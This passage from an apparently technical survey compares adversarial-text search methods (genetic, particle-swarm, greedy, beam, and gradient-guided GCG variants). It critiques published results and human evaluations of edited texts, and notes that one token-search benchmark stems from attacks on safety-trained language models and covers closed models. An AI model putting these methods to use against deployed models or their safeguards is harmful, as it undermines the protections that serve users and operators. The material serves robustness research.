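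None of these steps uses a gradient. Fitness is computed from the model's output, selection compares fitness values, crossover and mutation swap words, and the stopping rule checks the label. The search therefore needs only black-box access to the model, but it can take many queries. In TextAttack, the child above would take four queries, one for the text after crossover and three to compare the replacements.

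### The attack by Alzantot and colleagues

Later genetic searches are usually compared with the one in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). Its main step, a mutation called Perturb, picks a word at random, skipping articles and prepositions and favouring words with many close neighbours in a table of embeddings. It then looks up the word's eight nearest neighbours and discards any beyond a fixed distance.

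Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "good" may be close to "bad". Alzantot and colleagues therefore used counter-fitted embeddings, which have been processed further so that the nearest words are synonyms. These embeddings are separate from the target model, so using them doesn't require white-box access.

Next, a language model scores how well each neighbour fits the surrounding words, and Perturb keeps the best four. Finally, Perturb runs the classifier on the text with each of the four and inserts the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

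The first generation consists of 60 versions of the original, each with one such edit. If the version with the highest target probability gets the target label, the search ends. Otherwise, that version enters the next generation unchanged, so the best fitness never falls. The other 59 places go to children. Each word in a child comes from one of two parents, which are chosen by fitness, and the child then goes through Perturb. The search fails if no version gets the target label within 20 generations, or if it has to change more than 20% of the words in a review or 25% in the entailment task.

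Alzantot and colleagues tried this on two models. One was an LSTM, a kind of neural network older than BERT, that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The other did natural language inference, also called entailment. There, the search could edit only the second sentence of each pair and had to change the model's answer from "follows" to "contradicts" or the reverse.

The search succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews and changed 14.7% of their words on average. On 500 entailment pairs, it succeeded 70% of the time and changed 23% of the words. Alzantot and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the shortness of the second sentence in each pair. These sentences averaged nine words, so the 25% limit typically allowed only two changes.

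Alzantot and colleagues also applied Perturb greedily, without a population, to measure what the population contributed. This succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words on average, more than with a population. Some of the population's advantage may come from testing more texts, because a population of 60 uses many more queries than a single text. A full run calls Perturb about 1,200 times, with up to four queries per call, but they don't report how many queries either method used.

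Twenty volunteers labelled the sentiment of 100 edited reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They also rated how much 100 edited reviews differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues describe as a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

Nobody did the same for the entailment pairs, so the 70% may include edits that changed the relation between the sentences. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues got less favourable results in a later check on single-sentence film reviews. Crowd workers gave the original label to 65.5% to 74.5% of the texts that this search produced, compared with 90% of unedited sentences.

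Alzantot and colleagues also retrained the sentiment classifier with 1,000 edited reviews added to its training data. The classifier learned to label nearly all of these reviews correctly, but the search fooled it on new reviews as easily as before.

### Particle swarms and a larger stock of substitutes

Zang and colleagues changed both the replacement words and the way the population improves. They took replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, or basic units of meaning. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and the same sememes in at least one sense. This gave an average of 11 to 14 substitutes per word, compared with three or four from embeddings or a thesaurus. But words that share sememes aren't always synonyms. The substitutes for "pie" included "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham".

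The search is a particle swarm. All 60 texts stay in the population throughout, rather than being replaced by children. The program records the best version of each text so far and the best version of any text. At each step, a text may copy some words from its own best version and then some from the overall best. Early in the search, texts copy more from their own best versions, which keeps the population varied. Later they copy more from the overall best and become more alike. Mutation introduces new words, and it becomes less likely as more of a text's words differ from the original. When a quarter of the words have changed, the chance of a mutation is one half.

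For each word, a number called the velocity sets the chance of copying the corresponding word from the best version of the text. The formula that Zang and colleagues published raises the velocity where the text already matches the best version, which would make differing words less likely to change. TextAttack's version of the search raises it where the words differ, which is presumably the intended rule.

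Against a BERT classifier, the larger stock of substitutes mattered more than the swarm. With thesaurus synonyms, replacing the genetic algorithm with a swarm raised the success rate from 78.4% to 80.9% on single-sentence reviews and from 56.0% to 62.6% on entailment pairs. Keeping the swarm and replacing the synonyms with sememe-based substitutes raised it further, to 91.2% and 78.9%. (Two other combinations have identical results in the published table, probably through a copying error, so they can't serve for this comparison.)

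Both searches used 60 texts and ran for at most 20 rounds, but they may not have required the same amount of computation. In TextAttack's version, one swarm mutation tests every substitute for every word in the text, while a genetic mutation tests the substitutes for one word at a time.

### Searching with only the final label

With hard-label access there are no scores to serve as fitness, so selection can't rank the candidates that fail to flip the label.

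Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, avoid this problem by starting with a text that the classifier already gets wrong. They replace words with random synonyms until the label flips, changing up to 30% of the text. This usually changes far more words than necessary, so they then restore original words as long as the label stays wrong, starting with those that most increase the text's similarity to the original.

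The genetic algorithm begins only then, and its fitness is a candidate's similarity to the original text. A separate model calculates this, so measuring fitness requires no queries to the classifier. The algorithm uses its queries to check that each candidate is still misclassified. Mutation tries changing one of the replaced words back to the original. If that restores the correct label, mutation tries every synonym and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while leaving the label wrong. After crossover, the program discards any child that the classifier labels correctly or that is less similar to the original than the best text so far.

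This search first reaches the target output and then minimises the distance from the original text, which is d in Freiesleben's formula. This makes it closer to a search for counterfactual explanations than Alzantot and colleagues' search, which ignores distance in its fitness function and limits it only with a cap on changed words.

Maheshwary and colleagues measured the contribution of each stage against BERT:

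| Words changed | Film reviews (IMDB) | Entailment pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| After the random synonyms | 20.1% | 34.6% |
| After restoring original words | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| After the genetic algorithm | 3.1% | 16.7% |

Restoring original words removed most of the unnecessary edits, and the genetic algorithm then nearly halved the number left in the reviews. The complete search succeeded on 98.9% of the reviews and 94.8% of the entailment pairs.

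Human evaluators gave 96% of the edited reviews and 92% of the edited entailment pairs the same label as the originals. However, one of the successful edits printed in the paper is doubtful. The first sentence of the pair states that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the edit changes "ski" to "skating" in the second sentence, which is about reaching them. The classifier changed its label from "follows" to "neutral", which is correct for the new pair, so the edited text is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example.

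Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *HQA-Attack* that the genetic search wastes queries on maintaining a large set of candidates and easily gets stuck on a text that no small change improves. It may get stuck partly because all the children in a generation come from the same two parents. *TextHacker* (2022) reports that with 500 queries per text, its own search succeeded 10.0 to 13.1 percentage points more often than the genetic search on three entailment datasets.

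Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, do not use a population. They change one randomly chosen word at a time and decide whether to query the model with a candidate based on its quality and how often changes at that position have flipped the label before. All three works propose competing methods, which gives the researchers a reason to show the genetic algorithm's weaknesses.

### Several fitness values at once

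An edit should change the output, leave most of the text alone and preserve the meaning. Combining these aims into a single fitness requires weights, like λ in Freiesleben's formula. Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, keep three separate fitness values instead:

- the change in the classifier's output probability
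- the overlap with the original, counted as matching words in the same position divided by all the words in the two texts, with matches counted once
- the similarity in meaning, calculated by a separate model

For the five-word sentence about grapes, one changed word gives an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, and two changed words give 3/7, or 0.43.

NSGA-II, an established algorithm for problems with several aims, selects the candidates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Suppose three candidates have the values (0.6, 0.67, 0.9), (0.5, 0.43, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.43, 0.7). The first dominates the second. The first and third do not dominate each other, because the third changes the output more while the first stays closer to the original. In such cases NSGA-II gives priority to the candidate whose values differ more from the rest, which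 preserves a range of trade-offs.

The search runs for up to 60 rounds, and after each one, parents and children compete for the 64 places in the next population. Crossover also works differently. It cuts both parents at the same random position and exchanges everything after the cut, so neighbouring changes are more likely to stay together. For example, cutting candidates C and D after the third word would produce "green apples are rather palatable" and "green grapes are highly tasty".

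The search ends with a population of texts that compromise between the objectives in different ways, but an attack needs only one. To choose it, Mathai and colleagues multiply each text's two similarity values and divide the product by the 1.2 power of a language model's loss on the text, which is lower for more fluent text. This avoids setting weights during the search, but the exponent of 1.2 acts as a weight in the final choice.

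Averaged over three classifiers, the best version of the genetic search succeeded on 65.7% of short reviews and 36.5% of long ones. DeepWordBug, an earlier method that introduces typing errors, succeeded on 43.9% and 18.1%. But the best version of the genetic search also added typing errors to half of its population. When the search could only replace words, it averaged 50.3% and 27.0%.

In a study with 34 users, 94% gave the edited and original texts the same label, and 85% judged that the two had the same meaning. Mathai and colleagues' abstract describes the 94% as users who could not distinguish the edited texts from the originals, but users can give two texts the same label and still be able to tell them apart.

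### GAversary

Singh and colleagues' own search, GAversary, again uses a single fitness and black-box access with output scores. Its fitness depends on the gap between the scores of the correct and wrong labels, which the search tries to close. Each member of the first population starts with five mutations. Selection uses a softmax, and crossover works as in the example with C and D.

Singh and colleagues present GAversary's source of replacement words as new. Alzantot and colleagues look for the embedding-space neighbours of the word to be replaced, but GAversary hides that word and uses up to four words on either side to estimate which embedding would fit the gap. To replace "jumped" in "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", it would look for words that fit between "fox" and "over", whether or not they resemble "jumped". It then runs the classifier on the nearest matches and keeps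 the one that moves the output furthest towards the target.

A word that fits the context may not preserve the meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit many of the same gaps. Singh and colleagues set no minimum similarity and don't require the same part of speech, so their search allows such replacements. But some of the replacements they print look more like neighbours of the hidden word than guesses from its context. In a review about figures from a real-life story, "figures" became "numerals", a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. Elsewhere "the" became "per", although the program should skip such common words.

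The table compares GAversary with two other methods by each classifier's accuracy after the edits and the average number of queries per text. BAE uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the context, and A2T replaces words with synonyms, starting with the most important words. A CNN is an older kind of neural network than BERT.

| Texts and classifier | Original accuracy | After A2T | After BAE | After GAversary | Queries (A2T / BAE / GAversary) |
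|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, CNN | 76.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 16 / 59 / 92 |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 77.9% | 38.6% | 25.0% | 7.0% | 14 / 57 / 89 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 19.5% | 18 / 63 / 133 |
| News, CNN | 91.6% | 82.2% | 73.9% | 56.9% | 27 / 114 / 204 |
| News, LSTM | 91.6% | 77.5% | 73.5% | 62.1% | 25 / 116 / 205 |
| News, BERT | 95.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 73.2% | 27 / 123 / 218 |

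GAversary reduced accuracy the most in every row of the table, but it also changed more words. In its best case, the CNN on film reviews, it changed 21.4% of the words, compared with 12.9% for BAE. Across the table, it changed between 1.5 and 2 times as many words as the other two methods. A method that is allowed to change more words has an advantage, and Singh and colleagues didn't compare the three at an equal number of changes. They also didn't have people check whether the edited texts kept their labels.

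The query counts are hard to reconcile with the design. Singh and colleagues describe a population of 60 and found no improvement after 20 generations. A full run would need 60 × 20 = 1,200 fitness evaluations, plus the queries mutation uses to compare replacements. However, their list of settings gives a population of 20 and a limit of 30 generations, which makes 600 evaluations.

These are upper limits, because the search stops when the label flips. But five mutations for each member of the first population should take at least 100 queries with 20 members and 300 with 60, yet the averages for two of the film-review classifiers are only 89 and 92 queries. On news items, GAversary also failed on about 77% of the texts that BERT had labelled correctly, and those runs should have continued to the limit. Singh and colleagues built GAversary on TextAttack, which has an option to give up when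 no candidate improves. That might explain part of the discrepancy, but they list early stopping as a possible future improvement.

Despite its extra queries, GAversary took 66 seconds to attack the CNN on a sample of film reviews, compared with 666 for BAE. BAE has to run BERT to propose words, which probably takes longer than querying a small classifier. When the target was BERT, GAversary took 1,547 seconds and BAE took 1,484.

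The baselines are a poor test of the main claims. Singh and colleagues present both as suitable black-box comparisons, but they also say that A2T ranks words by gradient, which a black-box attack can't access. They include no earlier genetic search, so the experiments can't show that context-based replacements improve on the neighbouring words that Alzantot and colleagues used. Running GAversary with each kind of replacement would have tested this directly.

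They also leave out TextFooler, a greedy search from 2019. In Maheshwary and colleagues' experiments on the same film-review dataset, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a CNN, an LSTM and BERT to 2.8%, 3.1% and 11.5% by changing 14% to 17% of the words. All three accuracies are lower than GAversary's, and TextFooler changed fewer words. The two groups trained and attacked their classifiers separately, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they cast doubt on the claim that GAversary outperforms the state of the art.

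The target models also limit the conclusions. GAversary did best against the classifier that was least accurate to begin with, and BERT, the newest of the three, dates from 2018. The results show that small classifiers often fail when about a fifth of a short review changes, but they provide no evidence about larger language models. Other researchers have begun to include larger models in such tests, and Guo, Zhong and colleagues' experiments extend to GPT-4o.

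## Which search finds more for the same cost?

GAversary flipped more labels than the methods it was compared with, but it also changed more words and used more queries, so its higher success rate doesn't show that it searches better. Many published comparisons have this weakness. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that papers with a new search method often change the allowed edits or the constraints as well. The TextFooler paper, for example, compared its method with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search, although only TextFooler filters candidates by sentence similarity and only the genetic search filters them by fluency. Papers also attack different models, and most comparisons have left out search time.

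The set of allowed edits can matter more than the search method. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, the same greedy search changed the same BERT classifier's prediction on 20.6% of film reviews when substitutes came from word embeddings, 59.4% when they came from the thesaurus WordNet, and 78.6% when they came from HowNet.

### Two controlled studies of word substitution

Yoo and colleagues isolated the effect of the search method by varying it while keeping the allowed edits and constraints fixed. They attacked BERT and LSTM classifiers on film reviews and longer Yelp reviews, and BERT alone on entailment pairs. Testing these five pairings with three sources of substitute words gave 15 combinations. No search could change the same word twice. The original genetic and swarm programs could break the constraints during crossover, so Yoo and colleagues added a check.

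Their greedy and beam searches test every substitute for every word at each step. Importance ranking is a kind of greedy search that takes less computation. One version deletes each word in turn to see how much the score changes, ranks the words by that change, then goes through them once in that order and picks the best substitute for each.

The number of queries grows much faster for some searches than for others. For a 20-word text with 10 substitutes per word, importance ranking needs at most 20 + 200 = 220 queries. Greedy search needs up to 200 + 190 + … + 10 = 2,100, and beam search with a width of eight needs up to 15,400. A genetic search with 60 texts and 20 generations needs about 12,000, and a swarm search of the same size needs up to about 240,000. Most runs use far fewer queries because they stop when the label flips.

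The table shows some of the results for BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search | Film reviews, embeddings | Film reviews, HowNet | Yelp reviews, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking (deletion) | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.3% (238) |
| Greedy | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam of eight | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 67.3% (9,674) |
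| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The genetic search was less efficient than the beam of eight, using more queries in 11 of the 15 combinations and succeeding more often in only one. The swarm succeeded slightly more often than the beam, by 1.2% on average, but used about six times as many queries, even after Yoo and colleagues left out one extreme case. They tested only one genetic algorithm, at its original settings, and the ban on changing a word twice may have handicapped it, since later generations couldn't replace an earlier substitute with a better one.

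Yoo and colleagues also capped the queries per text, at up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, importance ranking did well at small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew. The genetic and swarm searches did worse. On entailment pairs, whose sentences are short, ranking the words didn't help enough to justify the queries it used.

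Beam search also made the smallest edits. With BERT as the target and substitutes from HowNet, beam search with a width of eight changed 2.4% of the words in the Yelp reviews that every search flipped, compared with 4.2% for genetic search and 6.1% for swarm search. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for anything longer than a few sentences, unless the number of queries doesn't matter.

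In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) questioned whether such benchmarks measure searching at all. They had tried to improve on these methods by estimating a gradient from output scores alone. Their program tries several neighbours of a word and records how much each one changes the score. It then averages the directions to those neighbours in embedding space, weighted by their effects on the score, shifts the word's embedding in the average direction, and inserts the nearest real word. Under Yoo and colleagues' constraints, this fooled BERT on 20.4% of film reviews with 33 queries, almost exactly the same share as greedy search with 35.

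A much cruder method did nearly as well. It went through the words in random order, tried a random allowed substitute for each, and kept it if the score improved. One pass succeeded on 11.5% of the reviews with about five queries, and repeated passes succeeded on 17.3% with about 15. The likely reason, according to Berger and colleagues, is that there are very few substitutes to choose between. At the required similarity of 0.9, the average word has only 0.72 neighbours in the embedding table.

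When Berger and colleagues removed the constraints and let each word become any of its 50 nearest neighbours, nearly every search succeeded. Repeated random passes reached 98.7% success with 16 queries, while greedy search reached 100% with 1,112. They conclude that the benchmark could not separate good searches from bad ones because the constraints were too strict and the classifiers too easy to fool.

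This conclusion holds for success rates but not for the size of the edits. Without constraints, the random passes changed 37.5% of the words in a film review, while greedy search changed 9.2%. Greedy search's extra queries produced a text much closer to the original, which matters a great deal for a counterfactual explanation. Success rates also differ more between the two extremes that Berger and colleagues tested. With HowNet substitutes, Yoo and colleagues' results for film reviews ranged from about 50% to 82%.

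Even the number of queries a single method needs is uncertain. For the genetic search on film reviews, Berger and colleagues list 2,659 queries and Yoo and colleagues list 516, although their figures for greedy search agree. The two genetic search figures may come from different versions of the benchmark.

### Fourteen searches with the same amount of computation

Counting queries is a fair way to compare searches that use only the model's scores. It undercounts the computation in gradient-guided searches, which also need backward passes, and in searches that run a second language model to propose words. Running time is also a flawed measure, because it depends on how each search is programmed. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared the version of GCG in *TROPT*, their software library for text searches, with a widely used version at identical settings. Both reached about the same loss, but one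 took 60 minutes on average and the other took 149.

Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore limited each run by floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs, and set the limit at 3 × 10^17, roughly the number used in one standard GCG run. They compared 14 searches on four open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each search had to find 20 tokens that made a given reply as probable as possible. The benchmark comes from research on attacks against safety-trained models.

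Each search ran 45 times per model, on 15 inputs with three random starts each. For every input and start, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the 14 searches by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged each search's ranks. Two average ranks had to differ by at least 1.48 to count as different under their statistical test.

HotFlip came last, significantly behind every other search. The version in this benchmark makes the swap that the gradient estimates to be best without testing it, so its result fits the earlier evidence that the gradient's first choice is often wrong. Su and colleagues also call their baseline HotFlip, but theirs tests 150 candidates at each step. The continuous methods GBDA and PEZ also trailed, as did two beam searches that build a text from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. The beam searches stop after adding a fixed number of tokens, sometimes using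 less than a tenth of the allowed computation.

Two GCG variants ranked highest. PAL, which draws its candidates slightly differently, had an average rank of about 3, and MAC, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, had one of about 3.5. GCG's average rank was about 4.5. Only PAL was significantly better than GCG.

A test by Su and colleagues also suggests that how a search chooses its candidates matters. Their search and the HotFlip baseline each tested 150 candidates per step for 2,000 steps, but only theirs spread the candidates over the whole passage. On one retrieval model, with one edited passage per dataset, their search got its passage into the top 20 results for 80.9% of new questions on one dataset and 65.7% on the other, about 15 and 17 percentage points more than the baseline. Their search also moved on to lower-ranked tokens when a step brought no improvement,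 so the spread of positions may not explain the whole gain.

The ranking in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark depended somewhat on the computation budget. A third of the full budget gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean an identical order). With a thirtieth, the correlation fell to 0.58, partly because the beam searches reached a low loss quickly and then stopped improving. Even then, PAL came first and HotFlip last.

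The order also stayed largely the same when Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four retrieval embedding models. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.94, and PAL, MAC and GCG were the top three.

Neither benchmark supports a conclusion about genetic algorithms, because none of the 14 searches uses crossover, which combines two texts into a new one. The closest is QCG, which uses selection and mutation by keeping the 128 best texts found so far and making random single-token changes to them. The 14 searches also don't include EPO, which adds a population to GCG.

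### How much does the gradient contribute?

The RAL search is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. It averaged about 5, statistically indistinguishable from GCG's 4.5. At first sight, this suggests that GCG's gradient contributes almost nothing.

The comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect, though. PAL ranked about two places higher than RAL, which derives from it, and that gap exceeds the 1.48 places needed for a significant difference. But even these two searches test different numbers of candidates per step, with 128 for PAL and 32 for RAL, compared with 512 for GCG.

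The number of candidates per step matters because the total computation is fixed. A standard GCG run tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. If we ignore the computation used for backward passes, RAL could test the same number over 8,000 steps and build on many more intermediate texts. Whether that makes up for choosing swaps at random depends on how common useful swaps are.

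Suppose 1% of all swaps are useful, meaning that they lower the loss. A batch of 32 random swaps has a 28% chance of containing at least one useful swap, so RAL makes about 2,200 improvements in 8,000 steps. GCG can make at most 500 however good its gradient is, although each is likely to be larger because it is the best of 512 candidates. Now suppose only one swap in 10,000 is useful, and the gradient makes GCG's candidates ten times as likely to be useful as random ones. RAL would make about 26 improvements and GCG about 200. With these invented numbers, random search can compete when useful swaps are plentiful but falls behind when they are rare.

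In the benchmark, all 20 tokens could become almost anything, and the text didn't have to make sense or resemble an original, so useful swaps were probably common, at least early in each run. They are much rarer when the edit must be small and readable, so a gradient could help more there. But if each of 20 words has only 10 permitted synonyms, a search can test all 200 single changes, and the gradient saves little. None of these studies compared gradient and random candidates for small, readable edits using equal computation.

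GCG may also waste some of the gradient's information, because it is as likely to test the last token in a shortlist of 256 as the first. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that language models mishandle, attributes errors in the gradient's estimate to tokens far from the current one and limits the search to nearby tokens. Cardoso and colleagues found that rank hardly mattered among the top 1,024 tokens, which suggests that the estimate may instead be too coarse to use more precisely.

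Gradients can also help a search choose which word to change, but the evidence for this is weak. Yoo and colleagues ranked words by the size of the gradient. In 12 of the 15 combinations they tested, this worked no better than deleting each word or replacing it with an "unknown" token and measuring the change in the score.

A fairer test would compare gradient-chosen and random tokens at the same positions. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) comes close to this design. Its search shortlists 50 tokens by gradient at a random position, tests them, and keeps the most damaging one. For each accepted edit, a control puts a random token in the same place. Because the search picks the best of 50 tokens and the control uses only one, any difference between them combines the effect of the gradient with the effect of testing more tokens. A control that picked the best of 50 random tokens would separate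 the two effects.

### Choosing a search by access

When white-box access is available and any token can replace any other, a GCG-style search that tests its shortlist is a sensible default. When replacements are limited to short lists of synonyms, greedy or beam search is simpler, and the evidence doesn't suggest that gradients would do better.

When only output scores are available, Yoo and colleagues recommend choosing between importance ranking and beam search based on text length and budget. All of these searches mainly change one word at a time, so they can get stuck when two changes help only in combination. *P(Yes)* (Stambler, 2026) addresses this problem in a related task, filling in several blanks that depend on each other, such as seats at a table. A language model scores each complete answer, and the search measures how much each single change and each pair of changes affects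 the score. It then subtracts the two single effects from the pair's effect to get the interaction. An example of an interaction is the extra effect that "get" had in Liu and colleagues' film review once "cinema" was in the text.

Stambler's search uses these measurements to propose several changes at once. On 128 logic puzzles, a search limited to single changes solved eight and ran out of moves after an average of 43 evaluations. A step based on pairs, followed by random changes to one or two blanks, solved 30 with about 217 evaluations. The second search used more evaluations, but allowing more hadn't helped the single-change search. The method might also work for text edits, though Stambler didn't try it. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, testing every single change, plus every pair of changes using the two best substitutes at each position, would take 200 + 760 = 960 queries.

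If a searcher sees only the model's final decisions, the search has to start from a text that already has the target label and then reduce the edit, as Maheshwary and colleagues' method does. If a chat model's answers vary between runs, a searcher can also estimate a score by repeating the question. This takes many runs. Even with 100, an estimate of a true 60% rate of "positive" answers would typically be about 5 percentage points too high or too low.

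The lack of gradients is not the only obstacle to searching a closed model. GBDA and PEZ need to feed averaged or adjusted embeddings into the model, but commercial services accept only text. RAL uses no gradient, but it needs to submit exact tokens, and in the benchmark it had access to the model's complete output scores. Of the 15 search configurations in Ben-Tov and Sharif's compatibility table, only three run on a closed chat model, and they have to calculate their loss from the text of its replies. Closed embedding services are easier to search because they return the whole list of numbers, so a search can measure even slight progress. Some services also return probabilities. Stambler used only the "yes" probabilities from the public interface of JEV, a closed model, to raise the number of puzzles the model solved from 9 to an average of 31.7 out of 47.

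A searcher can also look for edits on an open model that does the same task, then try them on the closed one. If no suitable open model exists, the searcher can train one to copy the closed model's outputs. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) describes a gradient-guided search on such a copy. Guo and colleagues' results with GPT-2 and BERT show that edits can transfer well between classifiers, but the searcher still has to query the closed model to confirm that each edit changes its output. An edit that was minimal for the open model may also be larger than necessary for the closed one, so it may need trimming before it can serve as an explanation.

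Cardoso and colleagues note that a substitute model can't guide a search for texts that activate a latent, because each latent belongs to one particular model.

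## What do the edited texts show about a model's robustness?

Robustness tests usually report accuracy under attack, which is the share of texts that a classifier still labels correctly after the search has tried to cause an error. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and a search flips 60 of those labels, its accuracy under attack is 30%. This calculation assumes that none of the 60 edits changed the correct answer. If 15 of them really turned a positive review into a negative one, those 15 new labels are correct. The search then exposed only 45 errors, and accuracy under attack should be 45%.

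*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes an example from a review that praises a film's makers for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The greedy search TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike", and a BERT classifier's label switched from positive to negative. "Baffling" is rarely praise, so the new label is reasonable. The test still counts it as an error because it uses the original review's label as the correct answer.

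An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore" when the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. An edit can also change the meaning but not the correct answer, as when it alters what a reviewer says about a film but not whether they liked it. A robustness score only requires that the correct answer not change, but many studies of edited texts measure whether the meaning stays the same.

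### What people make of the edits

Morris and colleagues asked people whether edits made by TextFooler and by Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search preserved the meaning of the text. Earlier studies had often asked how similar two texts were, but people may call texts similar merely because most of the words match. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 as the pass mark, TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's averaged 2.70. A grammar checker also detected added errors in 38% of all the edits.

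They then made TextFooler's rules stricter. Each new word had to have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the old one, up from 0.5, and the edited sentence had to have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original. The search also rejected any edit in which the grammar checker found a new error. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, but the search now succeeded far less often:

| Texts | Success with original rules | Success with stricter rules |
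|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity rule had the largest effect. Removing it brought the success rate back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

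Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to current synonym searches when edits have to preserve meaning and grammar. But Berger and colleagues found that these stricter rules leave few edits to try. The average word has fewer than one permitted substitute at a similarity threshold of 0.9, so the low success rates partly reflect good edits that the rules exclude. Some of the edits that met the rules exposed clear mistakes. In a review that tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, changing "film" to "films" switched the model's label from negative to positive.

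Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, came closer to measuring what a robustness score needs, because they asked people to label the edited texts. Their 378 participants assessed over 3,000 reviews, some unedited and some altered by one of nine searches to fool a sentiment classifier. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the unedited texts but gave the original label to only 71.9% of the edited ones. The searches differed widely:

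| Search | Texts given the original label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA (genetic) | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov (greedy) | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler (greedy) | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA (faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' search) | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS (greedy, WordNet synonyms) | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack (words proposed by BERT) | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 1.99 |
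| BAE (words proposed by BERT) | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE (words proposed by a language model) | 55.4% | 1.7 |

The first four did not differ significantly from unedited text. For BAE and CLARE, the labels were little better than chance. The particle swarm also did badly, although it flipped more predictions than most searches in Yoo and colleagues' comparison. Some of its apparent advantage may therefore come from edits that changed the correct answer.

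People disagreed with the dataset's label on 28.1% of the edited texts, but also on 11.2% of the unedited texts, so 28.1% isn't the share of bad edits. If every bad edit reversed the sentiment, about 22% of the edits would have to be bad to produce these results. If bad edits instead garbled the text so much that people guessed, the figure would be about 44%.

Morris and colleagues' judges doubted that TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning, but Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants usually still gave the edited texts their original label. Since a sentiment classifier is judged on the label, the steep fall in success under the stricter rules probably overstates how many of TextFooler's original successes were false. The comparison is rough, because Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words and deliberately sampled small and large edits equally.

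The participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the edited texts, compared with 21% of the unedited ones. That matters if the edits have to go unnoticed by a human reader, but a clumsy sentence can still expose a real error in the classifier.

Other tasks leave less room for loose substitutions, since a single word can make a false claim true. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used beam search and a language model that proposes replacement words. On a fact-checking dataset, their search flipped practically every label of a RoBERTa classifier that had already been trained on edited texts. The edited texts scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how similar their meaning was to the originals. People who checked a sample, nearly all of it aimed at that classifier,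 judged that only 7% of the edits preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

A search raises the share of edits that change the correct answer, because it keeps only edits that change the output, and a good classifier should change its output when the correct answer changes. Suppose a search tries 1,000 edits, of which 10 change the correct answer, and the classifier correctly changes its output for nine of those. If it also wrongly changes its output on 1% of the other 990, the search finds about ten real errors along with the nine correct changes. If that rate is only 0.1%, the search finds about one real error and the same nine correct changes. A successful edit is therefore less likely to expose a mistake when the classifier is more robust.

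For the same reason, checking edits in general gives little evidence about the successful ones. In *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive language models are to changes in a prompt, GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered benchmark items and found that the meaning had changed in only five. A robustness test needs the same check on the items where the model's answer changed.

### Why automatic filters let bad edits through

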